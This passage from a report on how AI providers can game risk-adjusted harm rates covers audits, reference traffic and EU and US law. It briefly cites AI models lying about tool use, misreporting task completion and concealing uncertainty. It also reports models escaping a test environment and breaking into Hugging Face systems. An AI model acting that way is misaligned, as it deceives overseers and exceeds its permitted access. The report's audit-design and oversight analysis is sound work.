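Medicare also reduces every private plan's risk scores by a fixed percentage to offset heavier coding. The cut was 3.41% in 2010, and since 2019 the law has required at least 5.9%. A uniform cut needs no medical records or sampling, but Dowd notes that critics object to it because some plans upcode much more than others.

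Applying a 5.9% cut to E in the running example shows the problem.

| Provider | E before the cut | E after the cut | O | O/E after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest labels | 200 | 188 | 240 | 1.28 |
| 40,000 requests wrongly moved up | 240 | 226 | 240 | 1.06 |

Both providers run the same system, which has a true ratio of 1.2. After the cut, the honest provider looks worse than it is, and the other still looks better than it is. Inflating E by a fifth also lowers the ratio by the same proportion as before the cut, so the incentive to inflate has not changed. A uniform cut gives the right ratios only if every provider inflates E by the same proportion and the cut offsets it.

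The Medicare cut also seems to have been too small. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, estimated that differences in coding cost Medicare an extra $12 billion in 2020, even with the cut in force, and Dowd cites its estimate of $50 billion for 2024. In January 2026, CMS (2026) expected the coding trend alone to raise the plans' risk scores by 2.45% in 2027. At that pace, growth in coding would cancel a 5.9% cut in about two and a half years. CMS also proposed to stop counting diagnoses from chart reviews that insurers could not link to a visit, which would remove one source of inflation instead of applying a cut to every plan. Other proposals that Dowd describes would base each plan's cut on its own observed coding, so that plans that exaggerated more would face larger cuts.

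### Reference traffic

An auditor can compare systems without using recorded risk by sending them reference traffic, a fixed set of requests that every system answers. The case mix is the same for every system, nobody has to assign risk scores, and the provider cannot exclude any requests. If the reference system causes 200 harms on a million shared requests and the provider's system causes 240, the ratio is 1.2. The auditor still has to grade both sets of responses with the same rubric, or the provider could reclassify its harms.

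Because harms are this rare, an auditor would need about 2.2 million requests per system for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference. Using only high-risk requests would cut that to about 390,000, but it would leave out the ordinary tier, which produces 108 of the provider's 240 harms.

The requests also have to resemble real use. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, OpenAI researchers Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether old public conversations could stand in for the private ones the company uses in its simulations. They used WildChat, a public set of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users agreed to the release of their chats, with identifying details removed, in return for free access to OpenAI's models.

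The researchers randomly sampled about 100,000 of these conversations and had five OpenAI models each write a new final response. A grader built on GPT-5 Thinking checked the responses for 19 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared the rates with those from real ChatGPT traffic. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the predicted rates were off by roughly threefold on average, and 95% of them were off by less than about elevenfold. WildChat also reproduced GPT-5.1's "calculator hacking" (using web search as a calculator) at close to the real rate.

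That is a good result for conversations two or three years old, but it is too imprecise to check a risk-adjusted harm rate. If the true rate is 24 harms per 100,000 requests, a prediction off by up to a factor of three could fall between 8 and 72. The dispute in the running example is over the difference between 20 and 24. Public replay could still expose a provider whose reported rate was twenty times too low.

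Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models by how often each kind of misbehaviour occurred, and the WildChat rankings matched the real-world rankings only moderately. The average correlation was 0.57, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Comparisons between systems should still be more reliable than predictions of their real-world rates, because every system faces the same requests.

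Prediction errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most relevant to agentic tasks, in which the model uses tools or works through several steps. These categories include lying about tools and misreporting whether a task is complete. WildChat contains few agentic tasks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

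Replay also misses harm that builds up over a conversation. The new model writes only the last response, and an older model wrote the earlier ones, so the test cannot show whether the new model would have made things worse for a distressed person over 50 messages. Replay also leaves out people who come to a system because they have heard that its safeguards are weak. Outside auditors rarely see a model's hidden reasoning. Without it, the average error in Sheahan and Carroll's test rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but errors in detecting whether a model had concealed its uncertainty grew about threefold.

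WildChat is also weak as a test because anyone can download it. A provider could train its system to answer those million conversations safely, which would lower its harm rate on them without making its users safer. This could also happen by accident if the dataset ended up in ordinary training data. Keeping a test's requests secret helps only once, because an auditor who sends them to the provider's servers has shown them to the provider. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that a sealed test set stops being independent as soon as its results guide revisions, and that rotating the cases does not solve this on its own. An auditor can check whether a system has learned the test by also running it on newly collected conversations of the same kind. A much higher harm rate on the new ones would suggest that it has.

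### Why the sample has to be unpredictable

A provider that knows which traffic auditors will check can clean up that part and leave the rest. In December 2025 Reuters reported, based on internal documents, that Meta had done something similar with scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Japanese regulators were checking the company's progress by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the ads it runs. Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity, which would reduce both fraud and revenue.

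Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users of the library searched for most when they found scam ads. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. They wrote that they wanted to make the ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 a week, and they found none in the last four days of the campaign. A legislator from Japan's ruling party said publicly that fraudulent ads were falling, and Japan did not impose the verification rule. Meta then used the method in other countries, with lists of keywords meant to "mimic what regulators may search for".

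Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that this was not misleading. He said staff had removed the ads from the company's platforms as well as from the library, and that fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platforms. He also said that user reports of scams had halved over the past year.

After the clean-up, the regulators' searches could no longer measure the total number of scam ads. If their keywords reached 1,000 of 10,000 scam ads and staff deleted those 1,000, the regulators would see a fall of 100% when the real fall was 10%. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the practice "regulatory theater". The deletions still removed real scams, and user reports are separate evidence that Meta's wider effort may have worked.

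An AI provider could do the same if auditors always tested the same 500 prompts about self-harm, or always sampled from the first week of a quarter. Its staff could fix those answers, and every fix would be a real improvement, but the auditor would learn nothing from it about other requests. To prevent this, the auditor should draw the random numbers only after the reporting period has ended and the provider has handed over a fixed copy of the log. If the log has to stay with the provider, the provider can instead hand over a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed an entry.

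### Private conversations and borrowed graders

Medicare rules require an insurer to hand over named patients' records when CMS selects them. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that AI companies usually cannot share users' conversations with outside researchers, and they published only aggregate rates from ChatGPT, so outsiders cannot check the real rates behind their threefold figure.

An auditor could work on the provider's own systems and take away only counts, not conversations. Re-scoring 100 high-risk requests and 1,000 ordinary ones, then reading all 240 counted harms and 40 exclusions, would involve only 1,380 conversations, or about one in every 700. Removing names and other personal details first would protect users further, although a detail such as the user's age may be the reason a request is high-risk.

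Restricting the audit to users who allow their data to be used is easier to defend, but it may give the wrong harm rate. If people who talk about suicide are more likely to opt out or delete their chats, the audited rate will be too low, and no sample of the remaining users will correct it.

Reusing the provider's grader would repeat its mistakes, though auditors may be tempted to do so because it is already set up for the task and uses the provider's own definitions. If the grader passed 40 harmful responses the first time, it will probably pass most of them again, and the audit will report near-perfect agreement.

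Sheahan and Carroll compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, using an OpenAI model as the judge. They warned that the judge might favour other OpenAI models. It is some reassurance that their ranking put 53 of 55 pairs of models in the same order as a ranking from Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic developed. They also repeated the comparison with a different judge and found almost no change, but that judge was OpenAI's o3, so the second test could not detect a bias that OpenAI's models share.

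Using a grader from another company reduces the risk but does not remove it. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that models from different families can still make the same errors. They cite an evaluation of a children's medical system in which AI judges agreed with one another more than with physicians. According to Conventus Law's *CMS Doubles Down on RADV Audit Changes*, CMS plans to use AI to help its auditors but will leave any decision that could cost an insurer money to certified human coders. An AI auditor could likewise let models do most of the sorting, as long as people also read a random sample of the responses that every grader had passed.

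## Rules on who controls the measure

Audits find gaming after it happens, but rules can prevent some of it, either by stopping people from changing a record once the outcome is known or by reducing how much the people who produce the rate gain from a low one. A provider could adopt the five rules described here without waiting for a law, but each still leaves some way to game the rate.

### Labels before grades

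The first rule requires the provider to record each request's risk score, adversarial label and inclusion decision before any grader looks at the response, and to calculate the rate from those entries alone. This prevents staff from excluding only the requests that ended in harm, because nobody knows yet which ones those are. It also prevents a scorer from raising expected harm (E) by giving high scores to the requests that turned out badly. To prove the order of events, the provider can send an outsider a cryptographic fingerprint of the labels before it runs the graders. The rule does not stop a scorer from rating every request too high from the start, and it does not affect how graders classify harms.

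Intent often becomes clear only later in a conversation, for example when a user who asked about poisons for a novel mentions a real neighbour. Security staff need to add a label at that point, and they can as long as it goes into a separate field that isn't used to calculate the harm rate. If a provider wants late labels to count towards the rate, its staff should look for adversarial intent in a random sample of all requests, including the harmless ones.

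### Scorers and graders with nothing to gain

People whose work is being measured should not write the scoring prompts, choose the graders or settle doubtful cases. This rule weakens the motive to use any of the three methods, and it matters most where a definition leaves room for judgement.

Commitment 8 of the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models similarly requires providers to assign four separate responsibilities for large-scale risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of how to interpret the commitment, notes that it reflects good practice in other safety-critical industries. If providers applied this division to a harm rate, the product team would own the risk, another team would run the scorers and graders, and a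 third group would check both.

A measuring team that is separate from the product team can still come under pressure, because both work for the same employer. Hospital coders record doctors' results rather than their own, yet staff told Bastani and colleagues that administrators may press coders to mark unclear infections as present on admission. The measuring team therefore needs a manager outside the product line, and the product team should have no say over the measuring team's budget or bonuses.

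### Change control

Every scoring prompt, threshold, grading rubric and list of counted categories should have a version number, a date and a written reason for any change. After a change, the provider should run the old and new versions on the same period's traffic and publish both results. This exposes a lowered threshold for the high-risk tier. It also exposes regrading, which changes the O/E ratio if the provider regrades only its own harms.

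Running the old and new versions side by side does not have to double the work. A random sample of 10,000 requests is enough to show that a new scorer puts 14% of traffic in the high-risk tier, compared with 10% for the old one. Harms are too rare for sampling, so both graders have to run on all the responses. A change also occurs when a supplier upgrades its model, and the provider needs to know about the upgrade while the old model is still available.

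A series of small changes can get past this rule. If six successive revisions each raise E by 3%, every side-by-side comparison looks harmless, but together they raise E by 19%, which would hide almost all of the 20% excess in the running example. The provider should therefore also publish the combined effect of all changes since the first version.

### Raw figures beside the adjusted one

Suppose the provider in the running example also records 60 minor outcomes that its harm rate does not count. It can lower its ratio from 1.2 to 1.0 in three ways, and each changes a different line of a full report.

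| Published line | No gaming | 40,000 requests moved up a tier | 40 harms excluded | 40 harms reclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk requests counted | 100,000 | 140,000 | 99,978 | 100,000 |
| Harmful outcomes among excluded requests | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Harms counted (O) | 240 | 240 | 200 | 200 |
| Outcomes in uncounted categories | 60 | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| Expected harms (E) | 200 | 240 | 200 | 200 |
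| O/E | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A reader who sees only the last line cannot tell the three gamed reports from a real improvement. With the other lines, the reader can add back the 40 excluded harms or ask why uncounted outcomes rose by two-thirds. The jump in high-risk requests is harder to interpret, since riskier traffic or more complete coding would also cause it.

Even with publication, a provider can falsify the other lines. But if it reports no harmful exclusions when there were 40, an auditor can check that false statement against the log, whereas staff can defend calling a user adversarial as a judgement.

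### Rewards that do not depend on one number

No bonus, contract or release decision should depend on the adjusted rate alone. If a team may launch a model only when its ratio is 1.0 or less, a team whose model has a ratio of 1.2 has a strong incentive to classify 40 harms as doubtful. The incentive is weaker if launch also requires that severe harms have not risen on reference traffic and that an outside re-scoring has confirmed the ratio.

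This rule reduces the motive for all three methods but doesn't remove it, because publicity is also a reward. New York's heart-surgery report cards affected surgeons mainly through their reputations, and many still said they had turned away high-risk patients.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a provider gains G by gaming the rate, has a probability p of being caught, and if caught pays a total penalty F, which includes giving back the gain. Gaming then costs p × F on average. To deter it, p × F must exceed G, so F must exceed G/p.

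If a ratio of 1.0 instead of 1.2 wins a provider a €2 million contract and the chance of detection is 5%, the penalty must exceed €40 million to deter gaming. If regular audits raise the chance to 25%, a penalty above €8 million is enough. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* gives the maximum fine for breaking the EU's incident-reporting duties as 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum is €30 million, which would deter gaming at a 25% chance of detection but not at 5%.

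Repayment alone is also a weak deterrent under this condition, because a provider that only returns its gain pays G, which is less than G/p unless detection is certain. For years Medicare recovered overpayments only for the members it had sampled. If auditors sampled 200 of an insurer's 20,000 members and the overpayments were spread evenly, the insurer would return 1% of its gain. Extrapolating to all 20,000 would recover the whole gain but add no penalty.

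The calculation treats the provider as a single actor that weighs money, but the person who relabels requests may be protecting a bonus or a launch date. A fine for an inflated E would sometimes punish an accident, because expected harm can jump when a supplier updates a model. A fine for breaking a procedure, such as changing a rubric without publishing results under both the old and new rubrics, is fairer because any provider can avoid it. Large fines can also discourage providers from publishing adjusted rates while publication is voluntary.

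### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires two groups of providers to report serious incidents. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and Article 55 applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, including those behind the main chatbots.

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that leads "directly or indirectly" to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* counts an incident as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it, even when a person made the final decision. For example, if a system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on it and harms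 the patient, the incident is reportable. This prevents a provider from reclassifying a harm by blaming it on the person who relied on the system.

The draft is looser on misuse. It covers harm from a system's intended use and from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", the AI Act's term for unintended uses that can be expected from ordinary human behaviour, but it leaves out incidents caused by users' "wrong, unexpected use". The provider first decides which uses it should have expected, so it has the same freedom as a provider that labels its own traffic adversarial. OpenAI's lawyers made that kind of argument when they called Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT unforeseeable.

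The guidance is still a draft. The Commission published it in September 2025 and took comments until November 7, according to its consultation page, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, updated after the Act was amended in July 2026, lists the final version as unpublished.

That amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also delayed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay covers only the chapter that classifies high-risk systems and sets their requirements. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems have not taken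 effect. The *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, accordingly give the two later dates for the reporting duty as well.

Once the reporting duty in Article 73 of the EU AI Act starts, providers will generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, but 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. They will also have to tell the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect an investigation. The draft guidance counts changes to log files as such alterations, so the article in effect sets a change-control rule for a single incident.

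Providers of general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents. The Commission gained the power to enforce their duties on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The law requires reports "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets specific deadlines. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists these as two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Providers keep the records for at least five years, which gives someone time to re-score them.

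The report must explain the root cause, including the inputs used and any circumvention of safeguards. A provider therefore can't leave out an incident because it involved a jailbreak. But a provider may group similar incidents in one report, so the number of reports may not match the number of harms.

TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that no obvious deadline applies when a model behaves in unintended ways without causing concrete harm. The AI Act also exempts research and testing before release. In July 2026, OpenAI models, including an unreleased one, escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts are debating whether the exemption should change. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes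 that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

### Incidents, not rates

These European duties are triggered by individual incidents, and none requires a provider to report a harm rate, adjusted or not. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticises the draft guidance for assuming that an incident is a single occurrence with a single cause, which would miss harm that accumulates across many interactions. For example, a system that gives slightly worse advice to a million people might never cause a reportable incident.

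Rates do matter indirectly. Under the draft guidance, providers should report breaches of fundamental rights only if they interfere with those rights significantly and on a large scale. One example is an identification system that "frequently" misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds, which can be established only by counting errors. The draft also treats a failure to meet the performance stated in a system's technical documentation as a malfunction. A provider that stated a harm rate there would be committing to it, but would have to report a worse rate only if serious harm followed.

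The July 2026 regulation gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, more power over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can order access to a system, make the company keep its data, appoint outside auditors, and fine a company that gives it incorrect or misleading information in response to a request. If a company answered a request for its harm rate with one that staff had lowered by relabelling traffic, that fine would be the closest thing in EU law to a penalty for gaming. So far the office's known questions are about incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. By September 2, 2027, the Commission must also issue guidance on how providers of high-risk systems should monitor them after release,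 and it could use that guidance to ask for harm rates.

### What American law requires

In the United States, the duty to report incidents comes from state law. California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. It concerns catastrophic risks, such as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so almost none of the harms in a chatbot's harm rate would qualify. It also did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, also requires incident reports.

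California may go further. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, two years after he vetoed a tougher bill, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026). His office announced the next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight on November 18, in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

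The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to the CBS News report *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It is relying on its existing power to act against unfair or deceptive practices, which it can use even when no incident has occurred. The FTC could use the same power against a company that misled customers by advertising a harm rate it had lowered by relabelling.

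Congress has passed no law on the subject. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals as of December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Those evaluators could see label changes as they happened, which neither an incident report nor an annual audit allows.

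### Whistleblowers and false-claims suits

Excluding 40 harmful requests from a million barely changes a provider's totals, but the employee who relabelled them knows what happened. Health care employees can expose similar misreporting through the False Claims Act, a US law from 1863. It lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over false claims for public money and keep a share of what the government recovers, usually 15% to 30%. In 2021 Sutter Health, a Californian health system, agreed to pay $90 million to settle a former employee's suit alleging that it had submitted unsupported diagnoses for Medicare Advantage patients.

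The act strengthens deterrence by using insiders to increase the chance of detection and by making a losing defendant owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. If the government's loss equals the defendant's gain, triple damages alone deter fraud whenever the chance of detection is above one in three.

The act protects only public money, so it would rarely apply to AI harm rates. It could apply if a government contract tied payment to an adjusted rate and the provider falsified the rate. It would not apply to a chatbot company that only games the rate in its own safety report, because the company would not be claiming government money.

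SB 53 offers AI employees some protection from retaliation, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible. The law covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor whose manager tells her to regrade self-harm answers as "poor tone" would probably fall outside it, since she isn't an employee and the harm isn't catastrophic. A rule against gaming would have to protect anyone who scores requests or grades responses, including contractors.

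### Outside auditors

*California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) summarises two California laws that would create a market for AI audits. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and the criteria for approving them are due by May 1, 2027. If someone sues an audited company over harm from its AI, the court can consider the audit but need not treat it as decisive. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems to register and meet standards of independence, starting in 2029. Neither law requires developers to be audited. Newsom's September order also asked agencies for recommendations on mandatory verification and on auditors who work inside the companies.

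Whether an auditor helps depends on who hires it. A provider that can choose among ten approved firms, and change firms every year, will tend to end up with one that accepts its risk labels, even if every firm is honest. A regulator could assign auditors and pay them from a fee on all providers. The EU's AI Office can already appoint its own auditors. An open letter that Uuk summarises calls for the EU to build more capacity of this kind, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

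### Objections

The most obvious objection to these rules is the amount of work they require. The re-scoring audit in the running example involved reading 1,380 conversations at ten minutes each. That is 230 hours, or about six weeks' work for one person, which is little for a company that handles a million requests a month. Running two scorers side by side after a change takes even less work. Reference traffic takes more, at about 2.2 million requests per system, and a small company could reasonably publish raw counts and skip the adjusted rate.

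A more serious worry is that disclosure helps attackers. A published scoring prompt would show which wording earns a low risk score, and if the same model also filters requests, people could use that wording to get past the filter. The provider can avoid this by giving prompts and thresholds only to the auditor and publishing a fingerprint of each version, which proves when a prompt or threshold changed without revealing it. Counts by category reveal much less, and OpenAI has already published rates by category for GPT-5.4. For weapons and other dangerous subjects, even a count might show that an attack is working, so a provider could report those figures only to a regulator.

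Some companies also fear that fixed definitions will go out of date as new kinds of harm appear. CDC, for example, had good reason to stop counting yeast in urine as an infection. Versioning allows any such change as long as the provider reports results under both the old and new definitions. Other companies complain that definitions are too loose. According to DLA Piper (2025), many terms in the EU's definition of a serious incident are undefined or vague, which makes it hard to build a reporting process around them. This vagueness would also make gaming easier, because a provider could defend almost any classification.
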